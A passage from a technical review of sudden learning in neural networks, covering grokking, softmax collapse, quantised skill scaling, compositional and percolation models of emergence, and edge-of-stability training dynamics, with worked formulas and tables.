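The experiments described so far concern changes over training time. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, instead asked what a model learns from different amounts of data. They analysed a single attention head that has to copy the previous token, which is the first step of the induction circuit. Their Bayesian theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable given the training examples and a prior preference for small weights.

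Only two attention patterns matter in this theory: attending equally to all positions (the uniform pattern) and attending to the previous token. With softmax, each corresponds to a separate minimum of an effective loss that includes the prior. With few training sequences, the uniform pattern has the lower minimum. The two minima are equally deep at about 300 sequences in the paper's main example, and beyond that the previous-token pattern has the lower one. The best solution therefore jumps from one pattern to the other. This jump is a first-order phase transition in the physicist's sense, and it becomes exact in the limit of very wide models and long sequences.

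The critical number of training sequences grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the length of each sequence. Increasing the length from 25 to 250 tokens would therefore require about 30 times as many sequences.

With linear attention, the model instead starts to attend equally to the whole context somewhere between 20 and 100 training sequences, through a continuous phase transition. The copying pattern then develops gradually as the data increases. Lavie and colleagues checked both predictions by training networks with Adam and by sampling networks from the Bayesian distribution, and the results closely matched the theory. They used random tokens and told the model the correct previous token during training, whereas a language model has to discover that copying is useful. The theory also leaves out the second layer, so the complete induction circuit could have a different kind of transition.

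Lavie and colleagues argue that the first-order jump gives no advance signal. Gopalani and Hu did find progress before the loss fell, but they followed a single model through training, while Lavie and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data. The same difference explains why linear attention can produce a sudden drop in the loss during training yet develop the copying pattern gradually as the amount of data increases. Attention may shift before the loss falls in a single run, even if a comparison of finished softmax models trained on 250 and 350 sequences shows only the jump.

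## Generalisation long after memorisation

During the plateaus described so far, the training loss stays high. A network can also answer every training example correctly but fail on new examples for a long time before it learns to answer those too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this delay in small transformers in *Grokking* and named it after a science-fiction novel's verb for understanding something deeply.

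### Division modulo 97

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a transformer with about 400,000 weights learned division modulo 97, where the numbers go from 0 to 96 and then start again, as on a clock. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. The researchers trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Each number was a separate token without digits, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the problems.

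Accuracy on the training problems was close to 100 per cent before step 1,000. Accuracy on the held-out half stayed near the 1 per cent expected from guessing until about step 100,000, and came close to 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000. The published plot has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look more abrupt than it was. On a linear axis, accuracy stays near 1 per cent for the first tenth of the run and rises over most of the remainder.

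The wait before the network generalised depended strongly on the amount of data. In another task, the network learned to combine permutations of five objects. When it trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the possible problems, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

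With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, models needed less than half as much data to generalise as with most other changes to training. However, the run on division generalised without weight decay, so an explanation of grokking has to account for both results.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer solves such a task. They trained it with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with the identity

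cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Each candidate answer c receives a logit built from cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With the frequency k = 1 alone, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer. With the network's five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores −2.0 against 5. Deleting any one of the five from the logits greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70 per cent.

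Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to track the circuit through training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the general solution develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
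|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Level | Falls further | Drops suddenly |

The network thus built the general solution over about 8,000 epochs in which its test loss hardly changed. On an unseen pair, the memorising parts of the network still add large logits to wrong answers. The network gives the correct answer only when the general circuit outweighs these contributions, which creates a threshold in the output. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds a similar effect in a solvable model, where leftover contributions from irrelevant features can delay high test accuracy even when the weight on the useful feature is almost right.

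The output threshold only partly explains the abrupt improvement, because the network's internals also changed faster at the end. The sum of its squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed, then fell sharply from epoch 9,400 as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when this would happen. Their two measures also require knowing the five frequencies, which they could identify only from the finished network.

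### Competition between two solutions

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) ask why training should replace a solution that already fits the data. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

L = cross-entropy + (α/2) ‖θ‖²,

where the cross-entropy is the usual loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the decay. If two circuits both give the right training answers, training favours the one that produces large logits from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one.

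A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so the sum of its squared weights grows with the training set, while the sum for a general circuit stays the same for any number of examples. Suppose that each memorised example adds 0.05 to the sum and that the general circuit needs 100. Memorising then needs a smaller sum than the general circuit below 2,000 examples and a larger one above. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the two sums are equal the critical dataset size.

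Separate experiments measured how large the weights had to be for each method. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the circular method needed weights of the same size however large the dataset was.

A difference in efficiency explains which solution a network ends up using, but the delay occurs only if the network also learns the more efficient solution more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised. The strength of each table was the product of two trainable numbers, so smaller starting values slowed its growth through the same feedback that occurs between layers. Grokking occurred when the general table was more efficient and had smaller starting values. When the two tables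 had equal starting values, test loss fell at once, and when the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. Varma and colleagues leave open why real networks learn the general circuit more slowly.

The best evidence for their account is a prediction they made before testing it. A network that has already generalised should return to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. It did, even though the smaller dataset contained no new examples. Test accuracy after this "ungrokking" fell sharply from high to near zero as the dataset shrank. The drop came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as expected if only the relative efficiency of the circuits matters.

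Near the critical size, the theory allows either one circuit to dominate or a mixture of both. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, long after they had fitted the training data. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that these networks moved through several general circuits, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last.

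They consider their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. The sharpness of the change also depends on the task having no circuits that are intermediate in both efficiency and how fast they are learned. A language model probably has many such circuits, because it has to learn spelling, grammar and arithmetic at once.

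### Large starting weights and fixed features

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic if the starting weights are large enough. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted the loss against the overall size of the weights. The training loss is shaped like an L, low for all weights above a certain size, while the test loss is shaped like a U, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data immediately, but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights into that middle range. At a learning rate of 0.001, the decay alone would halve the weights about every 690 steps with a weight decay of 1, and about every 69,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this account to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

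Large initial weights also favour the lazy regime, in which a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. The network can fit the training examples by combining its random initial features, but it generalises only when those features adapt to the task. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) credit Kumar and colleagues with showing that this shift from fixed to adapting features can cause grokking without weight decay in shallow networks trained on squared error.

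The balance between layers matters as well as their size, because it affects how strongly they amplify each other's learning. Nam and colleagues, drawing on work by Kunin and colleagues, connect this balance to both the lazy regime and grokking. In linear networks, balanced layers can avoid the lazy regime even if both start large. In a network with activation functions, it should also matter which layer is smaller. The features change if the first layer is smaller, but if the final layer is smaller they stay random and the network only learns how to combine them.

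Feature learning cannot explain every case, however. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed. They also induced it on arithmetic data by adding input dimensions of irrelevant information. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay by replacing the usual input, which has a separate entry for each number, with random 14-digit binary codes. The codes made the examples harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. The ease of memorising therefore seems to matter more than anything special about modular arithmetic.

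Prieto and colleagues also cite Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who treat grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order phase transition, like the one in Lavie and colleagues' attention model. A system can stay in the old minimum after the new one has become deeper, just as pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A first-order transition could therefore produce a long delay before the jump.

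### Logits that grow until rounding stops learning

Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to growth in the logits after a network has fitted its training data. In a ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c^L. If c is greater than 1, the network gives the same answers with more confidence, so its loss falls without it learning anything new. In small networks trained on modular addition, the updates soon pointed largely in the direction of this scaling, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

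The growing logits eventually saturate softmax so completely that rounding removes the rest of the gradient. Let the margin m be the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all other logits. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−m)). A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so when e^(−m) is small enough, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is zero, and so is the gradient on the correct logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated where it happens in three common number formats:

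| Number format | Margin at which the gradient vanishes | Probability left for all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 0.00000006 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

When Prieto and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving as softmax collapse set in. The collapse began earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers, and with small datasets it began before test accuracy had risen at all. Setting the gradient on the correct logits to zero by hand stopped generalisation much as the collapse did.

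One of the two remedies they tested, StableMax, replaces the exponential e^x in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. With this change, a network that had remained at chance on modular addition generalised after a delay, without weight decay. Its weights grew substantially as it generalised, which shows that grokking does not require weights to shrink.

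The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the current weights θ:

g_⊥ = g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ

⊥Grad prevents training from reducing the loss just by scaling up the weights. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 iterations, without an initial period of memorising. StableMax removed the obstacle that had stopped learning, and ⊥Grad also removed the delay before generalisation.

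Weight decay also opposes logit growth. Barron and colleagues showed that with weight decay and an optimiser such as Adam, the margin settles near ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the optimiser's formula. The usual value of 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of about 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit, so even networks with weight decay can run into the rounding error.

Barron and colleagues kept ordinary softmax but rewrote the calculation to avoid adding the tiny number to 1. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, their version averaged 100 per cent test accuracy, compared with 97 per cent for StableMax and 94 per cent for the standard calculation. On a harder task without weight decay, the accuracy of a network using the standard calculation fell from 61 to 23 per cent when the network reached the limit. With the corrected calculation, accuracy continued rising to 85 per cent.

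Rounding can also help a network to generalise. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trained a transformer on division modulo 97 with Adam and no weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Rounding errors repeatedly made the training loss spike, and test accuracy jumped with each spike until it reached 100 per cent after 500,000 training steps. Rounding may therefore have contributed to the original discovery of grokking. According to Barron and colleagues, whether such spikes help depends on what else controls the size of the weights.

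### Text that a model sees only once

Language models see most of their training text only once, so the loss on each new batch measures performance on unseen data. A model therefore cannot score perfectly in training but poorly on test data across the text as a whole. But some passages recur, and some patterns have only a few examples, so grokking could still occur in small parts of the data.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports such local grokking in a language model with 7 billion weights, trained in nearly a single pass over its data. The model went from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data. It was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward components. As the model began to generalise, it sent different texts along more similar routes, and the routing became more consistent from layer to layer. Researchers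 can measure these routes during training without a separate test set.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains both the contrast and the context needed to judge it. They used the model's exposure to these phrases in place of the usual division into training and test data. Generalisation came late in all five grammatical phenomena they examined. Afterwards, the model's internal directions for grammatical concepts better predicted which sentence was acceptable and spanned more dimensions.

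These delays resemble grokking, but they could have a simpler cause. A language model keeps training on new text, which may supply the examples it was missing. Power and colleagues trained their network on the same problems throughout, so new data cannot explain its late improvement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to withhold new examples of a pattern after the model had memorised the old ones. They could also look for a memorising circuit that shrinks as a general one takes over, as Nanda and colleagues did.

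Longer training does not guarantee generalisation. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations reached about 98 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of problem but stayed at 0 per cent on a held-out combination of numbers. This was a single run, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

Softmax collapse occurs in language models. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained a GPT model with 110 million weights and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were parts of fixed templates, such as "org" in "example.org". Calculating the loss with 64-bit numbers had slowed the growth of the logits in their image classifiers, but it did not in the GPT model. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 498 with the 64-bit calculation and 183 with the 32-bit one. Barron and colleagues note that margins large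 enough to cause collapse are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The GPT model also already predicted the affected 3 per cent of tokens almost perfectly, so losing their gradients probably did little harm.

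## Minimum scale for a skill

A language model learns a great many patterns, from common spellings to rare facts, and its loss averages over all of them. If each pattern has its own threshold, the model can learn them suddenly, one at a time, while the loss falls smoothly.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They call the separate skills and pieces of knowledge "quanta" and make three assumptions. A network has either learned a quantum or not, with nothing in between. It learns the most useful quanta first. And the share of the text that requires the k-th quantum falls as a power of k:

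p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), where α is positive.

Suppose that predicting each token takes exactly one quantum, and that the token's loss is b before the network learns this quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) Σ_(k>n) p_k ≈ a + constant · n^(−α).

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the number of weights N, so the avoidable part of the loss falls as N^(−α). If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the training set must contain about τ/p_k examples in total, so rare quanta need much larger training sets. The avoidable loss then falls more slowly with the number of training examples D, as D^(−α/(α+1)).

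The table shows the first ten skills of an endless list, with α = 1, a = 0, b = 1 and τ = 100.

| Skill | Share of examples | Training examples needed | Average loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 164 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 658 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 1,480 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 2,632 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 4,112 | 0.110 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 5,922 | 0.093 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 8,060 | 0.081 |
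| 8 | 0.9% | 10,528 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 0.8% | 13,324 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16,449 | 0.058 |

On the examples that need the tenth skill, the loss drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, but the average loss falls only from 0.064 to 0.058. Going from the fifth skill to the tenth takes four times as much data and roughly halves the average loss, as the formula predicts. Doubling the number of weights would have the same effect.

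Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 parity tasks. Each input named one task and contained 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits, different for each task, contained an odd number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell roughly along the predicted power laws. The curves for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the starting weights influence which tasks a small network learns. The researchers built the separate tasks and the power law into the data, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that natural language has the same structure.

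### Five skills predicted from one

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) calculated when a network should learn each parity task, and how abruptly, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Their model has a ready-made function for each task. Feedback between layers makes the function's strength grow along a sigmoid curve, at a rate proportional to how common the task is.

A real network first has to discover which bits matter. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues added one constant each for time, data and network size, and fitted it to a network that learned a single task. This network learned 22 times more slowly than the model with ready-made functions. It needed about 800 examples of the task and four hidden neurons. They then used the same constants to predict how a network would learn five tasks with α = 0.6. Their formulas give these values:

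| Skill | Share of data | Learning time, relative to skill 1 | Total examples needed | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,090 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,830 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

The formulas also predict a differently shaped curve for training time, data and network size. Over training time, a rarer skill takes longer to start improving and proportionally longer to rise, so all five curves look equally steep on a logarithmic axis. With d examples of a task, the skill reaches a fraction 1 − √(1 − d/800) of its full strength, which is 10 per cent at 152 examples, 50 per cent at 600 and 100 per cent at 800. As the network grows, each skill strengthens linearly over four neurons, so the fifth skill goes from absent at 16 neurons to complete at 20.

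The five skills appeared in the real network at about the predicted points, but the network took longer than predicted to perfect each skill, because several neurons shared the work and some learned slowly. With little data it learned less than predicted, so the later rise was more abrupt. Results varied most with network size, because in some runs the few neurons learned a rare task instead of a common one. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, but tested only when its skills appeared. With α = 0.9, the k-th skill appeared after a time proportional to k^1.9, as predicted, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long to appear as the first.

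In the same model, computation can be the limit. If computation is the number of skills a network has room for multiplied by its training time, it is best to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill that fits. A larger network has room for rarer skills, which take longer to learn, so network size and training time have to grow together.

### Skills made of other skills

The parity tasks are independent, but many real tasks combine several skills. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied such combinations in small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Each model trained on four of the eight combinations and had to generate all eight.

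The model first learned the combinations in its training data, and by about the 20th pass through the data it could also generate combinations that differed from these in one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two properties, appeared suddenly around the 40th pass. The model had learned the triangle's shape and size much earlier, but could not reliably make it blue until near the end.

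Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. If a network has a chance p of learning each of n parts at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

| Number of parts | Steps until P = 10% | Steps until P = 50% | Steps until P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

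The table uses p = 0.01. Increasing the number of parts from 10 to 100 hardly changes the length of the climb but delays its start by more than 200 steps, which makes the climb look more abrupt.

Part of the jump in the experiment comes from the scoring rule. Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities of getting the shape, colour and size right, and the average of the three rose much more smoothly. Exact-match scoring multiplies token probabilities in the same way. The late improvement in colour still reflects a change in the network, because it also appears when colour is scored separately. The order of learning held only partly for photographs of faces, where the model learned one new combination before those in its training data.

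Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe a more gradual process for language. They assume that understanding a passage takes a random combination of skills, and that mistakes on questions about it rise and fall with the avoidable part of the loss. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the scaling law they use gives a loss of 1.86, of which 1.61 comes from the unpredictability of language itself and 0.25 is avoidable. Ten times as many weights and tokens would lower the total loss by only 7 per cent, to 1.73, but would halve the avoidable part, to 0.12.

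Arora and Goyal prove that after such a tenfold increase, their method guarantees at least the same competence on pairs of skills as it did on single skills before. Another tenfold increase extends this guarantee to groups of four. Their proof does not assume that accuracies multiply, but multiplying them gives nearly the same rate. If the error on single skills falls from 10 to 5 per cent, accuracy on independent pairs becomes 0.95² ≈ 0.90, about the same as the earlier accuracy on single skills. Each step requires ten times the weights and ten times the data, so it takes about 100 times the computation. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually as models and data grow.

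They also point out that a model cannot have seen most combinations of skills. Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion possible groups of four, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be using combinations that never appeared in its training text.

### Links that join into one cluster

A model can also infer facts that its training text never states, if it has seen enough related facts. Suppose it has read that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer is tall. The shared property links the lawyer to the man, so the model can infer that lawyers walk too. It has no such link between lawyers and ringing, because only telephones ring. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) compare this to percolation, in which randomly added links suddenly join many small clusters into one large cluster.

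With E entities and K properties, the large cluster starts to form after about √(EK) links. The artificial language in the experiments had ten classes, each with 90 entities and 1,800 properties. The threshold for one class is therefore about 400 links, or 0.25 per cent of the 162,000 possible pairs. The cluster grows continuously from zero once the number of links passes the threshold. The transition becomes sharper in larger networks of concepts.

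Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on new sentences at every step. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and writing sentences from given words. Its accuracy at choosing descriptions for each entity stayed just above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, then rose to 30 to 35 per cent. Memorising pairs could have produced at most 20 per cent, so the model had begun to infer pairs it had not seen.

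Percolation predicts that the training needed before this last improvement grows as the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties would double it. The experiments confirmed this for descriptions. For unscrambling sentences about those descriptions, however, the training needed grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when the researchers doubled the number of entities, and they have no explanation for either value. Percolation therefore predicts when the knowledge becomes available, but not when a task that uses it starts to improve.

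*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies connectivity to model size instead of data. In this theory, a model can perform a composite task when paths connect every pair of skills the task requires, and the ability appears through a phase transition.

The three explanations predict different effects of extra training data. If frequency sets the threshold, more examples of a skill should make it appear earlier, regardless of the model's other abilities. If success at the skill is the product of success at its parts, examples of the weakest part should help most, and examples of parts the model already performs well should hardly help. If the threshold comes from percolation, new pairs of concepts should help much more than repetitions of familiar ones, and many pairs absent from the training data should become usable at about the same time.

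### The same ability at the same loss

In the quantisation model, the loss depends only on how many skills a network has learned. Two networks with the same loss should therefore have the same abilities, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds a joint scaling law on this idea, in which model size and the amount of unique text together limit the number of skills.

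Du and colleagues tested language models on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. Accuracy on two collections of exam questions began to rise when loss fell to about 2.2. Two sets of mathematical word problems had the same threshold, while performance on the other eight tasks improved smoothly from the start. On each task, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights fell on a single curve when performance was plotted against loss. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion weights and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, also followed common curves, but none clearly rose above guessing on the four threshold tasks.

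If loss determines ability, a threshold in loss implies a minimum model size for any fixed amount of data. Let η be the loss at the threshold and L_∞ the loss that remains however large the model is. For a scaling law L = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant, the minimum size is

N = N₀ (η − L_∞)^(−1/α).

More training data lowers the loss at every model size, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. This could explain why model families differ in the size at which an ability appears.

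It is unclear why four such different tasks share a threshold. The question format is probably not the reason, because a reading test on which performance improves smoothly uses multiple-choice questions much like those in the exams. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks with a threshold are simply harder. Lubana and colleagues include simultaneous improvement on several tasks in their definition of emergence, so they would look for a structure that all four tasks need.

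The 2.2 threshold applies only to Du and colleagues' own mixture of text and way of splitting it into tokens, so losses from other developers' models are not directly comparable. To check their findings elsewhere, they took published curves for Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, and found that most points again fell on common curves. But the published curves covered question answering and common sense, which had improved smoothly in their own models, so this check did not test the threshold.

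Later work supports the general idea more than the exact rule. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues also linked emergent abilities to the course of training, through competition between memorising and generalising circuits. The experiment with 80 partly reinitialised Qwen models counts against a strict rule, because the distribution of their training losses had a single smooth peak while their exam scores split into two clusters. Models with nearly the same average loss can differ in a particular ability, because a rare skill contributes so little to the average that small differences elsewhere can hide its effect.

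### The search for natural skills

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in the Pythia language models, using about 10 million tokens of text. For the six smaller models, the average loss fell as a power of size with an exponent of 0.083, so halving the loss would take about 4,000 times as many weights. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as expected if predicting them depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which the researchers attribute to several quanta contributing to the same prediction. They had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

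"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to identify quanta from inside a network. If a model uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, the gradients for those tokens should be similar. The paper took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by gradient. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered list. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

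The agreement is weak evidence, because the uncertainty is more than twice the exponent the test was meant to check. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 implies an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the avoidable loss would take over 30 million times as many weights if α is 0.04, but only about five times as many if it is 0.44. The method also used only tokens that the smallest model already predicted well, so it could not find the skills that larger models gain.

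*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model predicts the scaling exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. An alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, which fits published scaling laws better. Both models fail if skill frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, because they then predict no power-law improvement.

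The assumption that skills are all-or-nothing is also doubtful. Michaud and colleagues call it probably their riskiest assumption, and say that a smooth process might explain language models more simply. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually developed internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, so a skill that appears all at once can have parts that develop slowly. Skills may also depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. It also cites evidence that separating the loss by groups of examples reveals sudden improvements hidden in the average.

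Evidence from individual loss curves can become circular. If a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, every curve fits the theory. Researchers can avoid this by defining a skill, such as converting dates from one format to another, before looking at any curve, and then counting how often the training text requires it. The quantisation model then predicts the order in which a new training run should learn such skills. Nam and colleagues' method also predicts the timing of the later skills from the first, but they have tested it only on parity tasks. For percolation, Lubana and colleagues propose looking in Pythia's saved versions for structures whose formation predicts when abilities appear.

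## Oscillation, loss spikes and runaway growth in training

A large model's loss may fall smoothly for weeks and then jump within a few steps. It may then recover or diverge, meaning that it keeps rising until the run is useless. Gradient descent on the whole training set would never increase the loss if its steps were infinitely small, but steps of realistic size can overshoot and raise it.

### The largest stable curvature

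Suppose the loss has a valley with the cross-section L = ½cx², where x is the distance from the floor and c is the curvature. The gradient is cx, so a step with learning rate η gives

x_(t+1) = (1 − ηc) x_t.

If the curvature c is below 1/η, the weight approaches the floor from one side. Between 1/η and 2/η, it overshoots but lands closer to the floor each time. Above 2/η, it lands further away on the other side, and the oscillation grows. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, 2/η is 20. A curvature of 19 multiplies the error by −0.9 at each step, and a curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1. The error shrinks or grows at the same rate as the sound in the loudspeaker example.

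A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and each direction has its own multiplier. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, crosses the threshold first.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. The sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. In one network, trained on 5,000 small photographs with η = 0.01, the threshold was 200. Once the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, which spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then continued to fall overall, with many small rises.

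To show that the learning rate η limits the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues reduced η after 6,000 steps, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes this limit as theory predicts. For a common form of momentum that carries over a share β, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9.

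Smaller steps can keep the sharpness below the threshold, but they make training much slower. In a standard image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so staying below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009. In the smaller network, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that stayed below the threshold, compared with 1,000 otherwise.

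Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises, but they found that it rose less in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. They explained that sharpness often drops near the end of training with cross-entropy loss because the softmax saturates as the network becomes confident, which reduces the curvature of the loss.

### Self-stabilisation

A fixed valley that is too steep would throw the weights out. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why this seldom happens in a network. Bouncing across the valley at a distance x from the floor adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. The added loss is smaller where the valley is flatter, so the gradient also pushes the weights along the valley towards lower sharpness. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then approximately

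x_(t+1) = −(1 + ηy_t) x_t

y_(t+1) = y_t + η(α − βx_t²/2),

where α is the rate at which training raises the sharpness and β is now the strength of the opposing push. When y is positive, the oscillation grows. Once its size exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall. It drops below the threshold, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness rises again. After a change of variables, these are the equations for predators and prey, whose numbers also rise and fall in turn.

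The feedback is negative but delayed, so it can produce a spike. If the oscillation is a tenth of √(2α/β) when the sharpness crosses the threshold, the equations show the oscillation peaking at 2.5 times √(2α/β). If it is a thousandth, the peak is 4.1 times √(2α/β), because the sharpness climbs further before the opposing push becomes strong enough to stop it.

Meanwhile, training makes progress in the other directions. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent in effect minimises the loss subject to the constraint that the sharpness S stays at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes a single unstable direction and takes the initial rise in sharpness as given. Litman (2026) addresses that rise in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, deriving a formula which implies that the curvature must move towards 2/η from any starting point.

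### Several steep directions at once

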